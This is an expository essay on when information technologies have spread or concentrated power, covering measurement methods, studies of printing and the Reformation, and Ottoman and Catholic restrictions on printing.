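# When Information Technologies Have Spread Power and When They Have Concentrated It

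## What it means for a technology to spread or concentrate power

Information technologies are tools for recording, copying, storing and sending messages. Familiar examples are writing, the printing press, the telegraph, radio and the internet, and the newest is artificial intelligence (AI). Each of the older ones changed who could govern whom, sometimes spreading power and sometimes concentrating it. Wright (2008) writes in *Social and Technological Change in Western History* that early writing developed alongside state bureaucracies in Mesopotamia, where the few people who could read, mostly priests and officials, had much higher status than everyone else. Printing is known for spreading power, because Martin Luther's followers used it against the Catholic Church. Headrick (2010) argues in *A Double-Edged Sword* that Britain introduced telegraphs in its colonies to tighten its control over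 the people there. Both dissidents and dictators have used radio and the internet.

A new information technology can weaken one authority and strengthen another in the same years. A printing press that frees a town's preachers from their bishop, for example, may leave them dependent on the prince who licenses the press. Any claim that a technology spreads or concentrates power must therefore name who loses power and who gains it. In this example, power moves from the bishop to the preachers, or perhaps only to the prince. Decentralization of power is a shift after which more independent actors can act, speak or refuse without one authority's permission. Concentration of power is a shift after which fewer actors can decide for the rest or block them.

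### Deciding, speaking, monitoring and blocking

"Power" covers several abilities. One is deciding matters that bind others, such as a tax or an appointment. Another is speaking to many people at once, at least if the speech changes what they do. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) includes that condition, defining a media organization's power as the extent to which it can get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. A third ability is monitoring, which lets someone at the center see what people at a distance are doing. A fourth is blocking a message, a payment or a person.

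These abilities do not have to rise or fall together. *Political Effects of the Internet and Social Media* (Zhuravskaya, Petrova and Enikolopov) describes how the internet lets almost anyone publish and helps protesters find one another, while autocratic governments censor it and use social media for surveillance and propaganda. A dissident with a phone gains an audience, but the police also gain a list of the people she talks to. There is no common unit for comparing these gains, so whether she is now "more powerful" is partly a judgement about which ability matters more in her situation.

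In democracies, candidates can now reach voters without going through a party or a newspaper, but platforms' feed algorithms, which pick and order the posts each user sees, determine which candidates get noticed. The Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026) summarizes a lecture in which the economist Ekaterina Zhuravskaya made both points.

Some of the clearest evidence that parts of a technology can have opposite effects on power comes from factories. In *The distinct effects of information technology and communication technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) studied American and European manufacturers, separating tools that make it easier to find information from tools that make it easier to communicate it. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with better planning software, which keeps track of orders, stock and costs. In firms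 with data intranets, plant managers and workers had less. Bloom and colleagues propose that a manager who can look up the answer has less need to ask the boss, whereas one who can easily reach the boss ends up following instructions instead of using his own judgement. Treating both kinds of tool as a single "information technology" would obscure their opposite effects on centralization.

### Speakers, attention and equipment

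A technology can change how many people can speak, how the audience divides its attention among them, and who controls the equipment they all use. It can spread power in one of these respects while concentrating it in another. Much of people's hope for new media is based on the number of people who can speak.

Economists often measure how unevenly a market divides with the Herfindahl index. They take each participant's share, square it, and add up the squares:

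H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from nearly 0, when a great many participants have tiny shares, to 1, when one participant has everything. Suppose a city has ten printers, each with a tenth of the readers. The index is 10 × 0.10², or 0.10. Then a new technology lets a million people write for the public, and five of them attract 18% of the readers each. Those five contribute 5 × 0.18², or 0.162. The other 999,995 share the remaining tenth of the readers and, if they split it fairly evenly, add almost nothing. The number of speakers has grown a hundred-thousandfold, yet concentration has risen from 0.10 to about 0.16, the level that roughly six equal printers would produce. We therefore can't tell from the number of speakers alone how concentrated the audience is. The newcomers still gain something, because people whom no printer would have published can now publish, and some day they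 may need only a few hundred readers.

In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission drew up a Diversity Index for judging media concentration that ignored differences in audience between outlets in the same medium. The index gave each medium a weight (24.9% for radio, for instance) and divided that weight equally among the medium's outlets in a local market, so each station in a town with five scored 4.98%. In New York City, the New York Times and the Staten Island Advance received the same score, as Prat points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. A federal appeals court rejected the index.

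Audience figures are better than head counts but can still mislead. Prat imagines a country of 20 million people with two television channels, each with 10 million viewers. The first channel's viewers get no other news. Of the second channel's viewers, half also read a newspaper, and half use three other sources. The two channels have equal ratings, but they differ in what Prat calls attention share, which is the fraction of each person's news time that goes to a source, averaged over the whole population. The first channel's attention share is 50%, and the second's is less than 19%. When Prat and a colleague, Kennedy, estimated attention shares in 36 countries, they found at least one media organization with 8% or more in each country, Columbia Business School reports.

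None of these measures shows who controls the equipment used to publish. Ten printers who each own a press can publish without one another's permission, but if a million writers all publish through one company's computers, they can all be cut off at once, even when the Herfindahl index of their readership is low. Such a company holds a chokepoint, a part of the system that everyone needs and few actors control. Other examples are an undersea cable, a broadcasting licence and a supply of chips. Conversely, a newspaper with 90% of a town's readers has enormous influence, but it can't stop a rival from starting up as long as anyone can buy a press.

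### Delegation and independence

A subordinate can make more decisions without becoming more independent. Suppose a colonial governor settles forty matters a year on his own before the telegraph cable arrives and sixty afterwards, because ministers at home have become relaxed about leaving the small ones to him. The ministers can now learn within a day what he has done, reverse it, and dismiss him by wire. They have delegated decisions to him while keeping the ability to check and replace him. He would be independent if they could do nothing about a decision they disliked. Easier monitoring can even be the reason for the delegation, since a superior who can catch mistakes early risks less by delegating.

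The economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Subordinates hold only informal authority, which lasts as long as the boss values the working relationship more than interfering.

Distance used to limit a government's control over its officials abroad. In the nineteenth century, a letter from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) to London took about a month, and the reply took another. The governor usually had to act first and report later, so the minister responsible could only approve or condemn what was already done. A telegram took about four hours, which in principle let London decide matters in advance. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, read the telegrams alongside the letters and memos and concluded that the cable changed the colony's administration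 rather little, because letters still carried so much of the business. Historians have tended to assume otherwise. To show that a technology increased a government's control, they need evidence that the government used it to monitor its officials, as well as evidence that it could.

Telegrams between London and India show how supervised delegation worked in practice. In 1902, the minister in London approved an inquiry proposed by the Viceroy, the head of the British government in India, but told him that the commission must keep the power to hear some evidence in private. Another order in the same volume, *Telegraphic Correspondence with the Secretary of State for India* (1902, Qatar Digital Library), left London at 8.05 on a July evening and reached the Viceroy at seven the next morning.

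### How researchers measure the effects

It is hard to show that a technology caused a political change, because technologies don't arrive at random. Printers set up shop in rich towns with many readers, and those towns might have quarrelled with the Church even without printing. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which accident or geography, rather than choice, decided who got the technology first.

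The simplest method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a place affected by something with the change in a place that wasn't. In the textbook example, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992, and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment on the two sides of the border and found that the raise had not reduced employment, as the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains. In an invented political example, a radio transmitter opens in the north of a country, and the ruling party's vote there rises from 40% to 52%. In the south, where there is no transmitter, it rises from 40% to 47%. The estimated effect of radio is the difference between the two changes, 12 minus 7, or 5 points. This assumes that the north's vote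 would also have risen by 7 points without radio. Researchers can check whether the two regions followed similar trends before the transmitter opened, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

When no such before-and-after comparison is convincing, researchers often use an instrumental variable, which is something that makes some places more likely to have the technology but has no other connection to the outcome. Distance and terrain are common choices. Bloom and colleagues, for example, used a firm's distance from the place where the planning software originated.

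Suppose towns near a technology's birthplace were 20 percentage points more likely to adopt it than distant towns, and 4 points more likely to rebel. If nearness affected rebellion only through the technology, the extra adopters must account for the whole 4-point difference. The technology then raised an adopting town's chance of rebelling by 4 ÷ 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The estimate will be wrong if distance also affects rebellion in other ways. Nearby towns may, for example, trade with one another, speak the same dialect and obey the same prince. If those ties add 2 points of rebellion on their own, the estimate becomes 6 ÷ 0.20, or 30 points, when the true effect is 20. The error is larger if distance hardly affected adoption. With an adoption gap of only 5 points, the true effect would produce 1 point of extra rebellion and the ties would still add 2, so the researcher would report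 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 points, which is three times the true effect.

There is good reason to think this happens. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, reran 70 such analyses from 67 published articles. The instrumental variable estimates were larger than those from simple correlations in 68 of the 70, and at least five times larger in 24, even though researchers commonly adopt the method because they fear that a simple correlation exaggerates the effect. The gap was wider for weaker instruments in studies that relied on accidents of history or geography, but barely so in studies that used real experiments. The rebellion example would lead us to expect this pattern.

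Bad instruments are only one possible explanation. Poor records of who had the technology push a simple correlation toward zero. The method also captures the effect only on those whose behavior the accident changed. A study that used distance would measure the effect on towns that got a press because one was close by, but not on a capital city that would have had a press regardless. Even so, such historical estimates are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. The direction can also be wrong if the accident influenced the outcome strongly enough by some route other than the technology.

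A sound local estimate may not add up to a national one. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, distinguishes the effect of changing one place's status while all others stay the same from the total effect of the whole rollout. The two differ when effects cross borders. In the transmitter example, if southerners near the border could hear the radio and this accounted for 3 of the south's 7 points, then both regions would have risen by only 4 without radio, and the true effect in the north was 8 points, not 5. Butts also describes two studies of a US program for poor neighborhoods that reached conflicting results. One used distant areas as its comparison and found that poverty fell. The other used areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect, as we would expect if the benefits had spilled into those nearby areas.

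Butts's method can correct for spillovers that fade with distance, but a national government's reactions do not fade. If the government sees what radio does in the north and passes a national censorship law, the law affects the south too, and subtracting one region's outcomes from the other's removes the law's effect from the estimate. A researcher comparing districts could therefore correctly find that radio helped the opposition, even though it left the national government stronger than before.

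### Whether machines or institutions decide

An old debate about whether technology or institutions shape society underlies these measurements. Technological determinism is the view that a society's tools largely settle its political and economic order. Its slogan comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to that remark. Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, which revived the debate among historians of technology, uses it as an epigraph. The opposing view is that laws, owners, markets and police forces determine what people do with a machine, so the same machine will have different political effects under different institutions.

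Historians of the book have debated how much printing changed Europe. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press transformed it. Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, and most scholars in the field came to think he had refuted her thesis. Stallybrass disagrees with them. He concedes that the thesis has problems but holds that the case for printing's revolutionary effects is stronger than Eisenstein made it.

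Research on mobile internet suggests that both institutions and the technology itself shape its political effects. Approval of governments fell after mobile broadband reached an area, but mainly in countries that did not heavily censor the internet, which is evidence that institutions matter. The Royal Economic Society reports that the advantage of sitting members in US congressional elections shrank from about 11 percentage points to about 3, and shrank sooner where mobile broadband arrived sooner. Those districts shared one constitution, so differences in national institutions cannot explain the timing.

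Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different scales. Within one country and one decade, a licensing law or a postal rate can decide who benefits from a technology. Over a century or two, states that refuse a useful technology risk losing wars and trade to states that adopt it, so local choices matter less. The best test would be a technology that reached countries with very different institutions at about the same time. Similar outcomes would support the determinists, and different outcomes would support their opponents. Clean tests are rare because rulers wrote many of their laws about presses and transmitters in response to the effects these technologies had already had.

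## Printing and the Reformation in Europe

Early printing comes fairly close to such a test, because presses reached well over a hundred European towns, under many different rulers, within fifty years of the first one. Before printing, Europeans mostly copied books by hand, and the hundredth copy took a scribe as long as the first. Around 1450, in the German city of Mainz, Johannes Gutenberg began to print with movable type, small metal letters that a printer arranges into a page, inks, presses onto paper as many times as needed, and then rearranges for the next page. He had a Bible on sale by 1455.

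### What a press cost and who could stop it

Printing moved most of the expense to the first copy. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives the example of an Italian press that set the type for Plato's dialogues in 1483. Typesetting cost 3 florins for every 20 pages, while a good scribe charged about 1 florin to copy 20 pages, so typesetting cost about as much as three handwritten copies. The press printed almost 1,000 copies, which brought the cost of typesetting 20 pages down to about 0.003 florins a copy, not including paper, which was expensive.

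Starting a printing business was expensive. A full set of equipment in the mid-1500s cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, and the way to cast good type remained a half-secret until about 1540. A printer also had to buy all his paper long before he sold the books, so he usually needed wealth or a backer. In an interview excerpted by Market Designer (2010), the historian Andrew Pettegree describes printers stuck with 300 identical copies of a book, which they had to sell to people who did not yet know they wanted it. Printers eventually found enough buyers by selling across Europe.

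Books became much cheaper. Dittmar and Seabold, writing for LSE Business Review, estimate that prices fell 2.4% a year for more than a century, or about 91% over a hundred years. Part of that fall came from plainer books, and after adjusting for content and format they get 1.7% a year, or about 82%. The cost of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's, according to Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019). The economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues, in an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), that printers also had reason to produce shorter and simpler works for poorer, less literate readers.

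Gutenberg's assistants and partners carried the technique out of Mainz, and by 1500 sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press. Few authorities tried to stop printing from spreading. It fell outside the rules of the guilds, the associations that controlled most urban trades. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) describes the Church as a customer for papal decrees, prayer books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates it sold as relief from punishment for sin. The Church would have struggled to suppress printing even if it had wanted to, according to Rubin.

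Political division was a large part of the reason Luther's writings were hard to suppress. Germany belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of principalities, bishops' territories and self-governing cities under one emperor. Martin Luther taught at Wittenberg, in the half of Saxony whose rulers came to support him. Leipzig, about 65 kilometers away, lay in the other half, whose rulers led the Empire's campaign against him. A ban in Leipzig could not stop printers in Wittenberg from publishing his work. Luther circulated his ninety-five theses against church abuses in October 1517, and by the end of that year his writings had been printed in five cities, from Wittenberg to Basel. Zhao (2023) found in *Rethinking “Distance From”* that printers in 63 cities had published him by 1530.

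### Rubin's test of whether presses made towns Protestant

Protestant pamphlets usually ran to about eight pages, which made them cheap, easy to hide and short enough to read aloud in public. Printers produced about ten million copies between 1518 and 1530, according to an estimate Zhao cites.

It is harder to show that the presses themselves made towns Protestant, because printers favored large, literate places. Rubin recorded whether each of 756 cities in central and western Europe had a press by 1500, before the Reformation began, and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. About 30% of the cities with presses were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35% of those without, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But many of the cities with presses were in countries that stayed Catholic, and many had a bishop or a university. Rubin therefore adjusted for population, region, self-government,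 trade links, the presence of a bishop or university, and the distance to Wittenberg and to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate Protestant movement.

He then used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or partners and kept the alloy for casting type to themselves, so the trade started near Mainz and spread outward. In Rubin's data, a city twice as far from Mainz was about 13 percentage points less likely to have a press. The results with and without the instrument differ greatly.

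| Year | Effect of a press after adjusting for other traits (percentage points) | Effect using distance from Mainz (percentage points) | Cities in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 | 52.1 | 200 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 | 361 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 316 |

Rubin explains the gap by arguing that places where the Church was strong were quick to buy presses and slow to leave Rome, and that his adjustments could not capture all of this. If he is right, a simple comparison hides much of printing's effect. He thinks the effect shrank because more towns acquired presses, politics mattered more, and the Catholic Church fought back. Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) reports that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. His 2011 draft put the figure for 1600 at 57.4 points, based on towns in the Holy Roman Empire within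 ten miles of a press. The estimate is imprecise, since it roughly doubles depending on which towns are compared.

The 2012 version contains further signs of this. Rubin tested the simpler estimates for bias and found clear evidence of it for 1530 and 1560 but not for 1600, so for 1600 an estimate of 11 points is about as credible as one of 29. In another statistical model, his estimate of the 1600 effect was negative, though not distinguishable from zero. Lal and colleagues found that instruments tend to give larger effects than simple correlations in political science, which is another reason to lean toward the smaller number.

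Distance from Mainz could also have mattered for reasons unrelated to printing. Mainz was the seat of an archbishop who helped to elect the emperor, and his influence might have kept nearby towns Catholic, in which case Rubin's estimate is too low. The city also lies on the Rhine, a major trade route, and if news and preachers travelling along it helped the Reformation nearby, the estimate is too high. Rubin found that, among otherwise similar cities, those near Mainz were no more likely to have a bishop, self-government or access to water, and grew no faster.

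Zhao raises a more basic objection. By 1480, more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries had presses, so it is hard to see why distance from Mainz should still have kept a town from getting one in 1500. Distance and presses are nevertheless correlated in the data, but Zhao thinks this may be an accident of geography, since almost anything that varies smoothly across a map will correlate with the distance to almost any point on it. To illustrate this, Zhao simulated a country in which an idea spread from one place, then tested the distance from another place chosen at random. This irrelevant distance was statistically significant 94% of the time.

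Real data behaved the same way. Zhao took an earlier study in which distance from Wittenberg predicted which German cities turned Protestant, and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other locations. Distance from 24 of them also predicted the outcome, including Rome and Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. Cities closer to the pope appeared more likely to turn Protestant. Zhao tested Wittenberg, not Mainz, and Rubin's adjustments for region should remove some of the problem, so Rubin's result may survive. But the size of the effect he found deserves little weight.

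Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, again found that presses helped Protestantism spread, and that mechanical clocks had helped printing spread. The second finding suggests that printers settled where people already had technical skills. Towns with these skills may also have differed from others in their religious leanings.

### Competition between printers

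Rubin's data do not distinguish a town with one printer from a town with eight. Dittmar and Seabold counted the firms, using the names on more than 295,000 books and pamphlets printed in over 200 European cities between 1454 and 1600. About 40% of the cities with printing had a single firm, and only about a fifth had five or more. In cities with several firms, the firms often colluded. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate with some smaller ones, but it ended within a year because the two men died.

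The number of printing firms in a town mattered for religion partly because city councils were customers. German councils at first opposed the reformers, and they usually gave their official printing to one favored shop. That printer risked losing the work if he published Luther, and if he was the only printer in town, the council might invite in a rival. In a town with several shops, the others had no contract to lose and needed something to sell. Printers' own beliefs seem to have mattered less than these business concerns. Johann Grüninger of Strasbourg was a committed Catholic but printed Protestant works, and Johan Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther and the pope's condemnation of him.

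Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as their instrument because an open-minded town might attract both printers and reformers. A master printer's skills and contacts were hard to replace. His death weakened his firm, broke up any cartel he belonged to, and drew in newcomers, some from other cities. Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, found that a firm's output dropped sharply when its owner died but that the city's total output rose.

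The timing of printers' deaths is a better source of chance variation than distance from Mainz, since it had little to do with what their neighbors thought of the pope. Each extra firm that resulted from printers' deaths in the previous two years added about seven titles to a city's annual output, while the ordinary estimate, which doesn't use the deaths, is about three. Dittmar and Seabold report in their LSE article that book prices in a city also fell by 25% when one more firm set up there.

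To measure religious content, the researchers trained a program on the titles of works by 459 writers whose religion was known. It correctly identified the religion of 86% of them, then classified the remaining writers. Because Luther's popularity drew people into printing after 1517, the researchers measured competition by the number of firms in each city before that date. Cities with more competition before 1517 printed more Protestant material afterwards, and the result held when the researchers used only the competition that had followed from printers' deaths.

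Protestant printing was in turn associated with changes in the law. Many German cities passed ordinances that reformed church services, set up public schools and organized poor relief or other public services. Among 191 cities, those that printed one standard deviation more Protestant material between 1518 and 1521 were about 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. Before 1517, the cities that later passed laws had printed a similar religious mix to those that did not. Some cities may still have been keener on reform, but Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, confirm the link using printers' deaths.

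Even in the evidence from printers' deaths, the apparent effect of competition could partly be an effect of turnover. When an old printer died, the town got different printers as well as more of them, and a young man opening his first shop may have been more willing to risk printing Luther whether or not he had rivals.

Still, this is the best evidence that the effect of the press depended on the market around it. With the same machine, a town with a single printer who lived off council contracts produced less Protestant literature than a town with four competing shops. Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, markets and institutional change*, found that competition mattered most where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords, so it seems even to have made up for a lack of political freedom. But a big book trade was not enough by itself. Cologne published more editions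 than any other German-speaking city in the 1470s and 1480s, and it stayed Catholic.

### Print, preaching and manuscript

Most Germans could not read in 1517, which is an obvious problem for any account that gives printing the leading role in the Reformation. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the strongest case for such an account in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She thought the influence of print went beyond the sale of pamphlets. In her view, it raised the standing of the urban middle classes and let readers with no advocate for a cause in their own parish join others they had never met in supporting it.

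The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who had no doubts about printing's importance, had already called it "ridiculous" to say the press produced the Reformation. Robert Scribner later argued that Reformation ideas spread mostly through preaching and conversation. Those who credit the press and those who credit preaching can both be partly right, because the pamphlets and the preachers depended on each other. According to Dittmar and Seabold, clergymen and educated townspeople usually read the pamphlets first and then passed on the ideas by word of mouth. The Reformation in Zürich began when a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast with Zwingli as their witness. The city arrested them, and Zwingli defended them in a sermon that then circulated as a pamphlet.

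Other historians doubt that printing changed intellectual life as quickly as Eisenstein believed. Adrian Johns points out that people went on copying texts by hand for more than a century. McKitterick, in *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order, 1450-1830*, argues that Europeans took almost 400 years to absorb many of the changes, and that they used manuscript and print side by side. This is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden revolution in thought, but it has much less bearing on the Reformation, which only required that printers in cities like Basel could reprint Wittenberg pamphlets before anyone stopped them.

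In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) objects to the slogan in her title, a favorite among promoters of AI. She writes that people had reproduced images and words mechanically since the cylinder seals of ancient Mesopotamia, and that a press is useless without paper, roads and customers who can already read. In her view, cheaper books are just a cheaper commodity, and much of what printers sold was rubbish. She argues that democratization means giving more people a vote or a representative, which printing did not do.

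Drimmer is right about the word, but I don't agree with her that the slogan is simply a lie. Book prices fell by 80 or 90%, which let people read things they could never have bought from a scribe. The slogan is weaker as a claim about politics.

### From the pope to the prince

Before 1517 the Roman Church set doctrine for nearly all of western Europe. By 1600 large parts of Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, England and Scandinavia no longer obeyed it. Much of the power the pope lost went to governments.

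Once a town accepted the Reformation, it generally abolished the clergy's privileges and then seized or destroyed the Church's wealth. Princes did the same on a larger scale. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) treats this as a transfer of resources from religious to secular use, in which rulers took over church property and educated men who might once have joined the clergy went to work for the state. In England, Henry VIII broke with Rome, and under Elizabeth I the Anglican Church became an arm of the state.

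Cappelen and Hariri, in *Taking out the church, bringing in the state*, argue that the Church had been a rival form of government and that the Reformation gave rulers a chance to defeat it. Using records of who owned castles, they find that the Reformation was more likely where rulers were already strong enough to fight the Church. Victory then made those rulers less dependent on their societies, presumably because a prince with church lands had less need to ask his subjects for taxes. In the short run this helped absolutism, or rule without effective limits on the monarch, and held back economic development, but Cappelen and Hariri think the long-run benefits for development outweighed this harm. Since strong rulers were more likely to choose the Reformation, some of their later strength must have predated it.

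The Peace of Augsburg made the new arrangement law in 1555, letting each ruler in the Empire decide the religion of his territory, with exceptions for some cities that Catholics and Protestants were to share. This decentralized religious authority across Europe, from one pope to many princes and city councils. But the effect within a principality was closer to concentration, because the ruler who commanded the soldiers and collected the taxes now controlled the church as well. Lutherans in Lutheran territories had gained services and a Bible in their own language, but they had no more say over the official religion than their grandparents had.

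Those who wanted a larger share of power did badly. German peasants rose against their lords between 1524 and 1526 and printed a list of demands, the Twelve Articles. Luther rejected their grievances but urged the lords to settle peacefully, and the lords crushed the revolt. The peasants could use the same presses as the reformers but had no prince or city council on their side.

It is harder to say how much of the princes' gain came from printing. Rubin had to leave England, Spain, Italy and Scandinavia out of his main estimates because every city in each of them had the same religion, whether or not it had a press. His results, like Dittmar and Seabold's on religion, therefore come mostly from the politically divided lands of the Empire, where towns and small territories could adopt different religions. In a kingdom with a strong monarchy, the ruler's choice could outweigh anything a local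 printer did. Printing was lightly regulated in its first decades, but rulers restricted it once they had seen the harm printers could do to a church.

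## Rulers who restricted printing: the Ottoman Empire, Catholic Europe and England

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing books in Istanbul by 1493, about forty years after Gutenberg's Bible, yet nobody there printed a book in Turkish until 1729. Istanbul was the capital of the Ottoman Empire, whose sultans ruled Anatolia, much of the Balkans and, from the 1510s, most of the Arab lands. Their subjects had the same kind of press as the printers of Wittenberg and knew how to use it, so the technology alone can't explain the delay. Catholic rulers and the English Crown let people print in their own languages but tried to control which books they printed.

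### How printing could cost a sultan money

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) explains the delay by the effect printing would have had on the sultan's taxes. In its model, a ruler wants as large a share as possible of what his subjects produce. Taking it by force is expensive, so he also supports people who can persuade taxpayers that he has a right to it. For the early sultans these were mainly the ulema, the scholars of Islamic law. The sultan appointed their head, and preachers gave the Friday sermon in his name. In the sixteenth century one chief jurist ruled that the tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully rise to a half.

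The scholars' authority depended on teaching by word of mouth. A student read a text aloud to his teacher, who let him pass it on only after he showed he understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without a teacher, which would have made the scholars' support less valuable to the sultan.

Suppose the economy produces 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it. Printing raises output to 130, but the scholars who vouch for him lose influence, so he can collect only 12%. His revenue falls from 20 to 15.6, so he is better off without printing even though the country is poorer without it. If provincial landowners can vouch for him instead, and his share falls only to 18%, he collects 23.4 and has reason to allow printing.

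The general version is

R(θ) = β₀S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

where R is the ruler's revenue, S₀ is output without the technology, and β₀ is a constant that scales the share he collects. θ stands for how freely people may use the technology, from 1 (a complete ban) up to θ*, the most productive use. γ is the effect on his legitimacy, and is negative if the technology undermines him. When γ is above −1/θ*, revenue keeps rising as use becomes freer, so he allows everything. When γ is below −1, any use at all lowers his revenue and he bans the technology. In between, he permits it up to the point θ = −1/γ. If free printing would double output (θ* = 2), for example, he leaves it alone at γ = −0.3 and bans it at γ = −1.5. At γ = −0.8 he lets it raise output by a quarter and no further.

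Banning printing in one script is also easier than reading every title, which may be why Jews and, from the 1560s, Armenians could print in their own scripts while Muslims printed nothing in Arabic letters, the script then used for Turkish. Coşgel and colleagues argue that European kings had less to fear from printing because they had depended less on the Church since the thirteenth century, when universities ended its control of book production. A printer expelled by one European ruler could also set up under another.

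The Ottomans' adoption of guns is good evidence against historians' older view that a general hostility to new things delayed printing in the empire. The Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using firearms within a few decades of first encountering them in the 1380s, and most carried them by the middle of the sixteenth century. The model predicts this, since guns made conquests possible and taxpayers more obedient.

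By the eighteenth century the top of the religious hierarchy had become a closed aristocracy. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families. Sultans were relying more on provincial notables, who collected taxes and kept order, and who did not need to control what people learned to keep their influence. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III decreed that İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Hungary, and his partner could print in Turkish. They could not print religious works, a restriction that lasted until 1802.

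The explanation fits the dates, but nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues infer that printing threatened the sultan's legitimacy partly from the fact that Muslims did not print, which is what they want to explain. The idea can also be tested on only one change of policy, which came when Ottoman officials had other reasons to copy Europe, including a 1699 treaty that confirmed the empire's loss of territory.

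### Did the sultans ban printing?

Schwartz (2017) concludes in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* that the surviving sources do not support the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). Many histories report that Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic letters in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death, but no one has produced either edict. A Turkish historian mentioned one in 1911, and another pointed out five years later that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Schwartz traces the story to a rumor in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers picked up in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth.

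Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edicts are doubtful but think some severe restriction existed. They cite the decree for Müteferrika's press, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. This is weak evidence, because the phrase could describe a neglected art as well as a forbidden one. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* reports that the same decree lists as many as ten benefits of printing, as though readers needed convincing. Christians in Aleppo, inside the Empire, had also printed a New Testament in Arabic in 1706, so a ban on Arabic type, if there was one, did not stop everyone.

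Low demand may explain much of the delay. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists competing explanations, including the prestige of fine manuscripts, competition from cheap ones, and the difficulty of casting and setting Arabic script, whose letters join and change shape. Historians put Ottoman literacy at only 2 or 3% even around 1800. Istanbul's Jewish printers produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters, but many of their backers never got their money back. Müteferrika published seventeen books before his press stopped in the early 1740s, and only sixteen more appeared by the end of the century.

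Coşgel and colleagues reply that the trade grew quickly once the government relaxed the rules, with six new presses and 278 books in the decade after 1831. But demand had probably grown by then too. Müteferrika's weak sales do not prove that demand had been low earlier, because the government had not allowed him to print religious books, which were probably the largest part of the market.

Some of the scholars supported printing. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that the chief jurist assigned three judges to check Müteferrika's texts for errors, that senior judges revived the press after his death, and that a professor at a religious college was the first director of the new imperial press of 1797. This undermines the idea that the profession defended its monopoly to the end. It is less damaging to the model, which predicts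 strong opposition around 1500 and weaker opposition after 1700. The chief jurist's ruling also excluded law, theology, commentary on the Qur'an and the sayings of the Prophet, which were the scholars' own subjects.

The documents clearly show the restrictions after 1727, but not whether the sultans banned Turkish printing before then or never needed to.

### The Index of forbidden books

Catholic governments allowed printing but policed individual books, which took more work than banning the press. Their main tool was the Index, a list of works that Catholics were not to print, sell, own or read. The University of Paris issued the first formal one in 1544, and the University of Louvain, several Italian cities and the Portuguese and Spanish inquisitions soon drew up their own. Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index in 1559, and a papal commission replaced it in 1564 with a version that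 added general rules. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2022) describes the Index's three parts. The first named heretics and condemned everything they had written or ever would write, the second listed particular works by authors still in the Church, and the third dealt with anonymous books.

The pope considered the Index binding everywhere, but it had force only where a government adopted it. Bavaria, Portugal and the Habsburg Low Countries adopted it. France and most of Germany did not, and Spain used its own lists.

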